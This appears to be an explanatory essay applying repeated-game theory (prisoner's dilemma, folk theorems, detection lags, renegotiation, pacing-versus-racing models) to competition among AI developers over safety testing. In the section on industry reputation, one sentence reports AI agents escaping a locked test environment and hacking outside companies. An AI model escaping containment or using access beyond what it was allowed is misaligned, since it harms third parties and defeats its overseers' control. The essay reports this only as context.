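# Repeated interaction, reputation and the shadow of the future as brakes on corner-cutting

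## Why rivals cut corners, and why meeting again can stop them

The shadow of the future is how much expected later dealings influence a choice made today. It is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Economists use the idea to explain how firms keep prices high without a contract, and political scientists use it to explain why hostile states keep agreements that no court enforces. Researchers now also apply it to the companies that build advanced AI.

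Those companies compete on speed, and care takes time. A developer that tests a new model for two weeks instead of six reaches its customers a month sooner. Corner-cutting means saving time or money by taking less care than one would if rivals took care too. Restraint means forgoing such a gain when it is available. A developer can cut corners and still wish that nobody did. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

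### Two developers who meet once

The standard model of this predicament is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. Suppose two AI developers are each preparing a new model. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, to be careful (finish the safety tests and fix any problems they find) or hasty (release now and test as time allows). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below, in points, for the general game in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Here the points stand for whatever the developers value, such as profit after the expected cost of accidents.

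| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The temptation, T = 5, is the payoff for haste while the other player takes care. The reward, R = 3, is what each player gets when both take care, and the punishment, P = 1, is what each gets when both are hasty. The "sucker's payoff", S = 0, is the payoff for taking care while the other player is hasty. Game theorists call the careful choice "cooperating" and the hasty choice "defecting".

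If B is careful, A gets 5 points from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 1 point from haste and nothing from care. A gets more from haste in both cases, and B can reason the same way. So both are hasty and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. A promise beforehand would not help, because each developer would still gain by breaking it.

Other numbers produce the same dilemma as long as T > R > P > S. Axelrod adds that R must exceed the average of T and S, because otherwise the developers could escape the dilemma by taking turns at being hasty. With the payoffs above, taking turns brings each developer an average of 2.5 points a round, which is less than the R of 3.

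Researchers disagree about whether AI development has this shape. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for treating the race to build human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it. It argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest, because it raises several risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring a smaller prize than its advocates expect. If that is right, T may be lower than R, and the game becomes what Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes as a Stag Hunt. Each hunter would rather help catch the stag than chase a rabbit, and abandons the hunt only for fear that the others will, so developers in a Stag Hunt need reassurance more than threats.

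The payoffs could also differ in the other direction, as in the game Oye calls Deadlock. Both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no restraint worth sustaining. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which each round is a Deadlock: two unsafe companies get 2 points each, and two safe ones get 1. A prisoner's dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing everything at the end. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two that never do can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk passes about 13%. Whether real developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is both valuable and hard to get, depends on a similar calculation, and nobody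 knows the true risk.

### What changes when they meet again

Game theorists call a single encounter a stage game and a series of them a repeated game. AI developers are in a repeated game because they release model after model, sell to many of the same customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. One developer can therefore base its next choice on what a rival did last, and the rival has to consider how rushing now will hurt it later.

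The answer depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Axelrod writes it as *w*. It multiplies a measure of patience, since people and firms usually prefer a gain now to the same gain later, by the chance that there will be a next round at all, since a rival may go bankrupt, merge or leave the market. A developer that values next round's profit at 95% of today's, and sees an 80% chance that the rivalry lasts until then, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

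The second reading is useful in the laboratory because an experimenter cannot make people more patient but can end a game at random. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ran repeated games this way and notes that the discount factor includes the players' belief that they will interact again. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) applies the method to an AI race that lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round onward, the race stops after each round with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

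A future loss can outweigh a present gain. Suppose A starts out careful and then copies whatever B did in the previous round. If B is hasty from now on, it gains 2 points in the current round, getting 5 instead of 3. In every later round both developers are hasty, and B loses 2 points, getting 1 instead of 3.

With a discount factor of 0.9, all the later rounds together are worth nine rounds today, so B would give up 18 points to gain 2 by cutting corners. With Axelrod's payoffs, permanent care earns B 30 points and permanent haste earns 14. With a discount factor of 0.3, all the later rounds together are worth less than half a round today, so B would give up less than 1 point to gain 2. Haste then earns B more, 5.4 points against 4.3, although the payoffs and A's threat are the same. In a single meeting only the order of the four payoffs matters, but in a repeated game their sizes matter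 too, because they determine how much patience restraint requires.

The discount factor applies per encounter rather than per year, so rivals who meet more often have more to lose. If two developers value a payoff two years away half as much as one today, their discount factor is 0.5 when they release models every two years and about 0.92 when they release them every three months. Axelrod recommends splitting large bargains into small steps for a related reason. When a disarmament treaty has many stages, each side gains little by cheating at any one of them, and the other side can respond at the next.

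None of this works unless rivals notice when one of them cuts corners. The detection lag is the time between a departure from restraint and when rivals can react to it. In an adaptation of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod points out that rapid detection makes the next move come sooner and so lengthens the shadow of the future. AI developers can hide a good deal because they run models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms whose newest capabilities stay invisible to each other for a fixed time. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to abandon restraint.

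### Where the phrase comes from

The Ethical Spectacle (1995), a magazine, credits Axelrod with coining "shadow of the future", although earlier uses may exist. In his 1984 book, Axelrod wrote that because players might meet again, the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present". In a later chapter on how to promote cooperation, his first piece of advice is to "enlarge the shadow of the future". Axelrod wanted to know when selfish players cooperate with no authority over them, and the book is best known for the computer tournaments in which he tested strategies for doing so. In *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992), he recalled that his interest began with international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war.

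That origin helps to explain why his account assumes so little about the players. Cooperation depends, he wrote, on "the durability of the relationship", so the players need not like or trust each other. His best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where front-line soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate if attacked. Units in mobile warfare met a new enemy each time and did not have this reason to hold back.

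Oye soon applied the phrase to international relations, treating the shadow of the future as one of three circumstances that determine whether states cooperate, along with the payoffs and the number of players. Cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows, so a two-player model of an industry with several leading developers may make cooperation look easier than it is.

Cooperation in this sense need not be good for anyone else. Axelrod observes that collusion helps businesses and hurts their customers, and that a reformer may want to shorten the shadow of the future to prevent it. The record of price-fixing cartels is evidence about AI safety because a cartel member who refrains from undercutting the others and a developer who refrains from skipping tests both give up a gain today to protect a relationship.

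### Who does the punishing

A corner-cutter can suffer consequences later in three ways. The simplest is retaliation by rivals, as when B rushes and A rushes in response. This is the only one in Axelrod's basic model, where players know nothing about each other beyond their own past dealings.

A developer can also lose standing with its customers, investors and staff. Axelrod notes that a player acquires a reputation when others learn how it has behaved towards third parties. A hospital that hears its AI supplier concealed failed tests may switch to another, and a researcher may turn down a job with that supplier. Both would do so to protect themselves, even if they had no wish to punish the supplier, which makes their reaction more credible than a rival's threat. But they can react this way only if they find out what happened and have somewhere better to go.

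The last channel is damage to the whole industry's reputation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios counts this among several disclosures, some by Anthropic, that prompted growing demands for government intervention. Whether or not haste caused the escape, new rules would also bind developers that had no such incident. Concern for the industry's reputation only weakly restrains any single company, because that company bears only part of the harm it does, but it gives the others a reason to monitor careless companies.

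### When a threat is believable

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the single encounter above, the only equilibrium is for both developers to rush. A repeated game can have many equilibria, including some in which both developers stay careful because each fears what would follow if it cut corners.

Some of those rest on bluffs. Suppose A threatens to give its best model away free if B is ever hasty. If B believes this, B stays careful, A never has to act, and neither gains by changing course. But if B did cut a corner, A would ruin itself for no gain by carrying out the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such bluffs. It is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing after any history of play, including histories the players never expect to see. Every punishment in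 it is therefore credible, meaning that the punisher would want to carry it out when the time came. "If you are hasty, I will be hasty too" is a credible threat in the table, because A gets 1 point by answering haste with haste and nothing by staying careful.

With AI the same threat is harder to assess. Racing means developing AI capability at full speed, and pacing means holding it to the speed at which safety work advances. If racing raises the chance of a catastrophe that ends every developer's profits, then a developer that punishes a reckless rival by racing also endangers itself. It may prefer not to retaliate, and a rival that foresees this has little to fear. Fudenberg and Koh show that the prospect of mutual racing later can still give firms a reason to pace now. So the first question about AI is whether a threat to punish by racing is believable, and at what level of danger.

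A single decisive moment might remove this restraint. If two players know which round is their last, each does best by rushing in that round, since nothing comes after it. Taking care in the round before then can't secure later cooperation, so they rush there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. In a game with a known end, the future "casts no shadow", as Dal Bó puts it, because nobody has reason to believe a threat to punish. A developer might treat the first AI system able to build its own successors as the last round, if it expected the system's owner to gain a lead that no rival could ever close. Caring more about the future might even make matters worse. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed in a model of conflict over time that a longer shadow of the future can reduce cooperation. If winning now determines who is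 strong in every later year, the developer that cares most about those years has the most reason to rush.

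## What the folk theorems prove and what they require of rival AI firms

With the payoffs above, the threat of responding to haste with haste kept both developers careful at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.3. A short calculation gives the lowest discount factor at which the threat works.

### How much patience restraint needs

Suppose both developers follow the grim trigger, the strategy of being careful until anyone is hasty and then being hasty for ever. Let δ (delta) be the discount factor. One point in this round and in every later round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + ... today, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A developer that stays careful gets R every round, worth R/(1 − δ). A developer that turns hasty gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when

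R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the requirement is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer that values next round's payoff at least half as much as today's has no reason to cut corners first.

The threat is again credible. It is also the harshest possible in this game, because a hasty developer gets at least 1 point whatever its rival does. So if the grim trigger can't keep both developers careful in every round, no other strategy can.

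A bigger prize for haste or a milder punishment raises the required discount factor. If mutual haste were worth 2 points instead of 1, for example, the developers would need a discount factor of 0.67. If accidents made mutual haste worse, the requirement would fall. But if P dropped below S, a developer would do better by staying careful while its rival rushed, and the threat to answer haste with haste would no longer be credible.

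### What each theorem added

The grim trigger is the simplest case of a folk theorem, a result showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game. These results are called folk theorems because game theorists knew and passed on the earliest version before anyone published it. That version was flawed because it allowed players to threaten punishments they would not want to carry out.

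Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a punishment that every player is willing to carry out. After any breach, the players switch to an equilibrium of the stage game and stay there, and no player gains by departing from it alone. If the players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the stage-game equilibrium does. Friedman discussed only Nash equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that the strategies are also subgame-perfect.

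Rivals can often hurt a cheat more than ordinary competition would. In a European competition case, Compagnie Maritime Belge, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one targeted company's ships. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that threats of such harsher punishment can sustain any outcome that is feasible and individually rational. An outcome is feasible if the players can produce it through some mixture of their available choices. It is individually rational if each player gets more than its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

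Harsh punishments tend to hurt the punisher too, so the punisher needs an incentive to carry them out. Earlier proofs relied on a threat to punish anyone who failed to punish, and so on without end. That works for players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher loses 2 points a round while holding the culprit to zero. Each layer of punishment must then be longer than the one before it. Players who discount give almost no weight to the far end of a very long punishment, so the scheme fails at any discount factor below 1.

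Their solution for two players is a short, mutual punishment. After a breach, each player minimaxes the other for a set number of rounds, and then both return to cooperation. If either departs from the punishment, the count restarts, so complying is the quickest way back to cooperation. In the developers' game, minimaxing a rival means being hasty. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of mutual haste are enough, because a player who breaches gains 2 points and then loses about 3.4.

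Three or more players may be unable to minimax each other simultaneously, so Fudenberg and Maskin reward the punishers with slightly more in every later round than they would otherwise have had. This works only if the game allows the punishers to be rewarded without also rewarding the culprit. They therefore require the set of individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. In their three-player example, which fails this condition, everyone always gets the same payoff. Two players can hold the third to zero in a single round, but no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, because someone can always do better by deviating.

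AI developers partly meet the dimension condition. Their profits can rise and fall separately, so rivals can take customers from a careless company and keep them. But a catastrophe that hit every developer equally would leave no way to punish the culprit alone. Friedman's theorem does not need the condition, so an understanding backed only by the threat of a return to ordinary competition avoids this problem.

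These results assume that every player sees what every other player did. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) drops that assumption. Firms in the model see the market price but not how much the other firms sell. The price falls when a cartel member secretly sells too much, and it also falls when demand happens to be weak. When the price falls below a set level, members start a price war of fixed length. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and honest firms lose profits. They still can't ignore a low price, because cheating would then be profitable.

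Suppose neither developer in the game can see the other's testing. Each round they learn only whether a public accident has occurred, and they can't tell whose model was at fault. The chance of an accident is 10% if both are careful and 40% if one is hasty. After an accident, both are hasty for a fixed number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortest punishment that deters haste is eight rounds, instead of two when they can see each other's work. Two developers that never cheat can expect about 23 points each in total, compared with 30 if they could see each other's work. The lowest discount factor at which such punishments can sustain any care rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

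Much of that loss comes from punishing both developers for what one may have done. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) studies games in which players see a public outcome that depends on everyone's actions and on chance. It proves that patient players can still reach any feasible, individually rational payoff if the evidence meets certain conditions. The main condition is that a departure by one player must produce a different pattern of public outcomes from a departure by any other. The evidence can be noisy, as long as it shows over time which player departed.

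Punishment lowers the developers' combined score less when they know who the culprit is. In a round when both developers are hasty, they get 2 points between them. If only the culprit has to be careful while the other is hasty, they get 5, and the culprit gets nothing. In practice, a company found to have skipped tests might delay its next model while its rivals went ahead. An incident report that names the company and the cause is therefore more useful for this kind of restraint than a count of incidents across the industry.

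### Reaction time and the number of rivals

The calculation so far gives a cheat one round of advantage. If its rivals take k rounds to react, it collects T for k rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, δᵏ must still be at least 0.5, so the developers need a discount factor of about 0.71 if the reaction takes two rounds, 0.84 if it takes four, and 0.92 if it takes eight.

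A point received when the reaction begins is worth δᵏ today, so rivals have to react before a future payoff loses half its value. A developer that values a payoff two years away half as much as one today will hold back if it expects rivals to react within two years.

This limits the benefit of meeting more often. Releasing a model every three months instead of every two years raises that developer's discount factor. But if rivals still need two years to discover a skipped test, the breach now lasts for eight releases, and the requirement is just as hard to meet. More frequent releases help only if they also lead rivals to discover breaches sooner. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) reaches the same condition for treaties between states, where it depends on the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag.

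The number of rivals matters as well. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work this out for firms that sell the same product at the same cost. Together the firms can earn the monopoly profit, and each of n equal firms gets 1/n of it. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all the profit for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Holding the price is worthwhile if

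δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Cheating becomes more attractive as the number of firms grows, because each has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to capture. At a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could keep the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost. If rivals take k periods to react, δᵏ must be at least 1 − 1/n for n firms, which gives these minimum discount factors.

| Equal firms | Reaction after 1 round | Reaction after 4 rounds |
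|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

These figures probably overstate the temptation for AI developers. In the pricing game, a firm that undercuts its rivals wins every customer, while a developer that releases an AI model a month early wins only some. But safety has a free-rider problem that the pricing game lacks. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the risk of disaster can depend on the losers' safety efforts as well as the winner's. When it does, each player is tempted to rely on the others' care.

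The prospect of new entrants weakens restraint even when there are few rivals today. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that new firms will reduce profits however the existing firms have behaved, so an existing firm has less to lose from retaliation. The immediate gain from cheating stays the same. A developer that expects newcomers to match its models within a year has little reason to keep to an understanding with its current rivals, and the newcomers are not part of it.

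### Leaders, laggards and changing fortunes

Restraint is easier to sustain between firms of equal size. In the pricing game, a firm with a share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. A firm with a 10% share therefore needs 0.9, and the arrangement holds only if the smallest firm meets its threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares, which usually reflect underlying differences in cost or quality. Fearon finds a similar pattern in treaties. If two states would suffer equally without an agreement, one with unequal terms is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break it.

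The gap between AI developers also changes as they work. In a standard repeated game, every round has the same payoffs, but a developer that rushes this year may start next year with better technology. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, criticise repeated-game models of arms races for leaving out stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from one period to the next. In their own model, two states accumulate AI knowledge and compete to be first to reach "transformative" AI, and new technologies can cause accidents that harm both states.

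Stafford and Trager show why a laggard would refuse a leader's offer to pay it to stay out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing some technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with states that agree not to seek weapons.

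When being first is very valuable, rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. That condition is hard for AI companies to meet because their relative positions change with each release, so such a deal can fail even if the companies are as patient as before.

Patience also changes over time. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, shows that the prices colluding firms can sustain depend on both the level of the discount factor and how much it varies. A developer that is patient on average may still be desperate in a quarter when it is running out of money. If its rivals can see that quarter coming, they have less reason to hold back before it. Ivaldi and colleagues also list innovation as a factor that makes collusion harder, because a firm that expects its next invention to put it far ahead has less to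 fear from its present rivals.

### Why safety effort is harder to observe than price

A seller has to tell customers its price, and a rival can usually learn it by asking one of them. Sellers can offer secret discounts, but rivals tend to notice the lost sales. Safety effort happens inside a company, where rivals can't easily see how long staff tested a model, what they tried, which problems they fixed or which warnings managers overruled. Even a rival that knows the testing lasted six weeks can't tell whether anyone acted on the results.

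Effort also has no common unit, so rivals have to agree on what counts as cutting a corner before anyone can punish it. Two companies can agree to charge $20, but they may honestly disagree about whether one thorough test is worth three quick ones. A company accused of a breach can always say that it found a more efficient method, and it may be right.

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a developer is being careful, because serious accidents are rare and careful companies have them too. Suppose again that both developers turn hasty after any accident whose cause they can't identify. If the chance of an accident is 1% when both are careful and 3% when one is hasty, restraint needs a discount factor of about 0.99. If haste only doubles the chance, from 1% to 2%, no discount factor below 1 is enough, because false alarms use up everything the developers would gain by being careful.

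Inspectors, published test results and protected whistleblowers could make effort easier to observe. But information about a rival's capabilities can have a different effect from information about how careful it is. In an earlier model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues find that this holds mainly in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead, while rivals that learn they are far apart compete less. In less decisive races, the calming effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone better off.

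The result is a reason to design inspections that show how a company tested its model while revealing as little as possible about what the model can do. It doesn't count against inspections that would make it possible to punish a careless rival later, because the game happens only once and leaves no chance for such punishment.

### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Even if rival developers met all these conditions, they might not be careful. Mutual haste in every round is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor. Many unequal arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose A is always careful and B is hasty in six rounds out of ten. A averages 1.2 points a round and B averages 4.2. This is a bad deal for A, but it is slightly better than the 1 point A would get from mutual haste, and sufficiently patient developers could sustain it.

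Some undesirable patterns need less patience than restraint does. If the developers take turns being hasty, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual haste, a discount factor of 0.25 is enough to sustain the pattern, compared with 0.5 for permanent mutual care. Two developers too impatient to stay careful together might therefore still settle into taking turns being hasty.

The standard objection to using folk theorems to explain behaviour is that they allow almost any outcome and so predict almost nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues accept this, writing that economic theory "says little" about whether a particular industry will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that if players can agree to drop a punishment that hurts them all, the cooperative outcomes they can sustain may be strictly limited.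 This narrows the range of equilibria, but by removing some of the cooperative ones.

The usual reply is that the theorems are more useful for ruling outcomes out. Two developers with the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.4 will not both stay careful in every round, whatever they promise each other. Ivaldi and colleagues use the minimum discount factor to compare industries and to judge whether a merger would make collusion easier. A government could similarly assess whether a new inspection rule would lower that minimum for AI developers.

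That reply seems right, but it supports only a modest use of the theory. Proving that restraint is impossible under given conditions gives a definite result, but if restraint is possible, we still need to know what the developers expect of each other, and only evidence about real behaviour can settle that. Talking can help, because if the companies publicly agree on one standard, each has a reason to expect the others to follow it, though they still have to agree on which standard to adopt.

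### Patient rivals bargain harder

Rivals may all prefer some agreement to none and still want different terms. A developer with many safety researchers might favour long tests, while one with few might favour a limit on the size of new models. Fearon observes that the folk theorems imply a bargaining problem in practically every repeated game of this kind, because there are so many outcomes to choose from. The patience that makes an agreement enforceable therefore has a drawback that earlier writers on the shadow of the future had largely overlooked.

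In his model, two states first bargain over two deals, each preferring a different one, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce the deal they choose. The bargaining is a war of attrition, in which both sides go without the benefits of a deal until one gives in. The more a side cares about the future, the more it gains from getting better terms for years to come. Waiting also hurts it less, because it values an agreement next year almost as much as one today. So when both sides care more about the future, both hold out longer.

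Let x and y be the values of the two deals to the side that prefers x, as shares of a total benefit of 1 a year. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each side loses per year without an agreement, and let r be the yearly discount rate, which is lower for more patient players. If the sides do not settle at once, the expected delay in years is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Suppose two developers can split the benefit 60–40 or 40–60, and each loses 0.1 a year until they agree. They can expect to take about seven months to agree if they value a payoff two years away at half of one today, and almost three years if they value a payoff ten years away at half of one today. More patient developers would therefore race for longer before agreeing, although any agreement they reached would be easier to enforce.

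The result depends on some restrictive assumptions. Fearon allows only two possible deals and acknowledges that real negotiators could usually divide the benefits in many more ways. His model also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately. The delay shrinks when going without an agreement is harmful. If each developer lost 1 a year without a deal, as much as the whole benefit of the deal, the seven-month wait would fall to about two and a half months. Developers that believed a race was very dangerous would have a strong reason to settle quickly, as long as they believed it at the same time.

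Fearon also points out that hard bargaining can be an encouraging sign, because parties that expect nobody to keep an agreement have no reason to fight over its terms. AI companies that argue for months about the details of a safety standard may therefore take it more seriously than companies that sign one quickly.

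## When the punishment for racing is more racing

Any safety standard that AI companies agree on needs a penalty for breaking it. The most readily available penalty is to drop the standard and race, which a company can do immediately, without a court or anyone's permission. But racing also raises the disaster hazard, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that ends every company's profits, so a company that punishes a rival this way may endanger itself. In a price war, by contrast, firms lose money but can stop later and still be in business.

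### Why rivals might forgive a breach

No player would abandon a subgame-perfect punishment alone, but Farrell and Maskin point out that the players may want to abandon it together. Under the grim trigger, a single hasty release by B leaves each developer with 1 point a round forever, instead of the 3 each would get if both were careful. Neither gains by being careful alone, but both would gain by agreeing to overlook the breach and be careful again. If B expects that agreement, the threat of punishment does not deter B from a hasty release.

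An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it can lead to is worse for every player than another situation it can lead to. The prisoner's dilemma has a punishment that passes this test. The culprit takes care for a time while the victim is hasty, and then both return to care. With the payoffs used so far and a discount factor of 0.9, one round of punishment is enough to deter cheating. If B cheats, it gains 2 points but loses 3 in the next round, which are worth 2.7 today. A gets 5 points in that round instead of 3, so it doesn't want to forgive B. B accepts the punishment because refusing would restart it.

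This is harder in other games. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two firms competing on price can share the monopoly profit under this test only if each gets at least almost a third of it. A price low enough to punish a very small firm would cost its large rival too much.

For AI developers, such a punishment would require the culprit to pause while its victim races ahead. The victim will want to carry it out only if racing ahead alone is worth more to it than both developers keeping a careful pace, which depends on how dangerous racing is.

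### Treaties that countries enforce by polluting

Environmental treaties pose a similar problem, because a country that punishes a polluter by polluting also harms itself. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) applied the renegotiation test to treaties with any number of members. Suppose each country can cut its pollution at a cost of 4, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 1. If N countries all cut, each gets 3N − 4.

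With two countries, each gets 2 when both cut pollution. If one cheats, it makes amends by cutting for a round while the other pollutes. The other then gets 3, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving, so it carries out the punishment. With three countries, each gets 5 when all cut. To punish a cheat, the other two both have to stop cutting, and each then gets 3. They would rather forgive and get 5, so the threat fails. If only one of them punishes, the threat still fails, because the other would still be cutting and would lose by it.

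Full cooperation can survive only among (b + c)/d countries or fewer, where c is the cost of a cut, b is the value of each cut to a country that pollutes, and d is its value to a country that cuts. If a cut costs 149 and is worth 1 to every country, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 in total. If a cut costs 4 and is worth 3 to every country, the same 150 countries would each gain 446 from full cooperation, but no more than two can sustain it. Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain full cooperation among all countries only when the total gains are small. He had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

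This is discouraging for an industry with several leading developers, but part of the analysis may not carry over to AI. It depends on diplomats being able to meet and renegotiate openly. Barrett finds the renegotiation test less compelling for firms whose cooperation is illegal, because they may be unable to meet. AI companies that fear competition law might also find it harder to agree to forgive a breach, which would make their threats to punish one more believable.

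The other is that a country in this model always loses by cutting pollution on its own, however serious the problem. But Barrett writes that banning ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country joined. If racing is dangerous enough, an AI developer might also hold back out of self-interest.

### A race with a safety threshold

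Fudenberg and Koh calculate how dangerous it would have to be. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Firms that pace together advance at speed *g*, which keeps their capability exactly at the threshold.

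There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a disaster hazard, which may grow the further past it the firm goes. If the firm pauses, the hazard continues until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The model includes no other harm, and Fudenberg and Koh note that it would be easier to keep firms pacing if they also cared about society's losses.

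Before any disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always race. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level on the threshold pace together. If one gets ahead, the other races, and the leader decides when, if ever, to slow down and let it catch up.

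### Three levels of danger

In this example, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold. If both pace for ever, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40 times its current rate of profit. If both race for ever, the multiple is 1/(2 + λ). If one races while the other keeps pacing, the multiple is 1/(1.5 + λ) for the firm that races and 1/(3 + λ) for its rival.

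| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Racing against a firm that paces | Pacing against a firm that races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The outcome changes at two values of the hazard, (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − *g*)α = 1.0.

Below 0.5, each firm does better if both race than if both pace. Whatever its rival does, each firm can also guarantee itself at least the payoff from both racing by racing itself, so the two cannot pace forever in any equilibrium.

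At hazards between 0.5 and 1.0, the racing and pacing patterns are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. At a hazard of 0.8, a firm that broke away would get 0.43 if its rival kept pacing, more than the 0.40 it gets when both pace, but only 0.36 if its rival raced too. A firm can't bring about the better equilibrium just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead waits for a rival that never stops racing. The firm gets 0.3396 times its initial profit by waiting, slightly less than the 0.3448 times it would get by racing at once.

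Above 1.0, a firm that breaks away does worse than if it had kept pacing, even if its rival never responds. Pacing, unlike the racing pattern, is an equilibrium.

Both cutoffs compare the hazard with growth in profits. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, each firm's profit growth rises by 0.5 per unit of time. If only one switches, its profit growth rises by 1.0. A firm that expected racing to permanently add 30 percentage points a year to its profit growth would be tempted to break away until the hazard reached 0.3 a year, which is about a 26% chance of catastrophe every year. In the model, firms may therefore start to hold back only at a level of danger that other people would not accept.

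If a firm values a payoff two years away half as much as one today, one unit of time is about 8.7 years, and the two cutoffs are roughly a 6% and an 11% chance of disaster a year. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then reduces growth by less. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4 per unit of time.

### Why the threat to race can be believable

Between the cutoffs, firms need a reason not to break away, and the prospect of a race can be that reason. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if each firm prefers it to mutual racing. Firms can sustain it with a grim trigger, which punishes any break from pacing with permanent racing.

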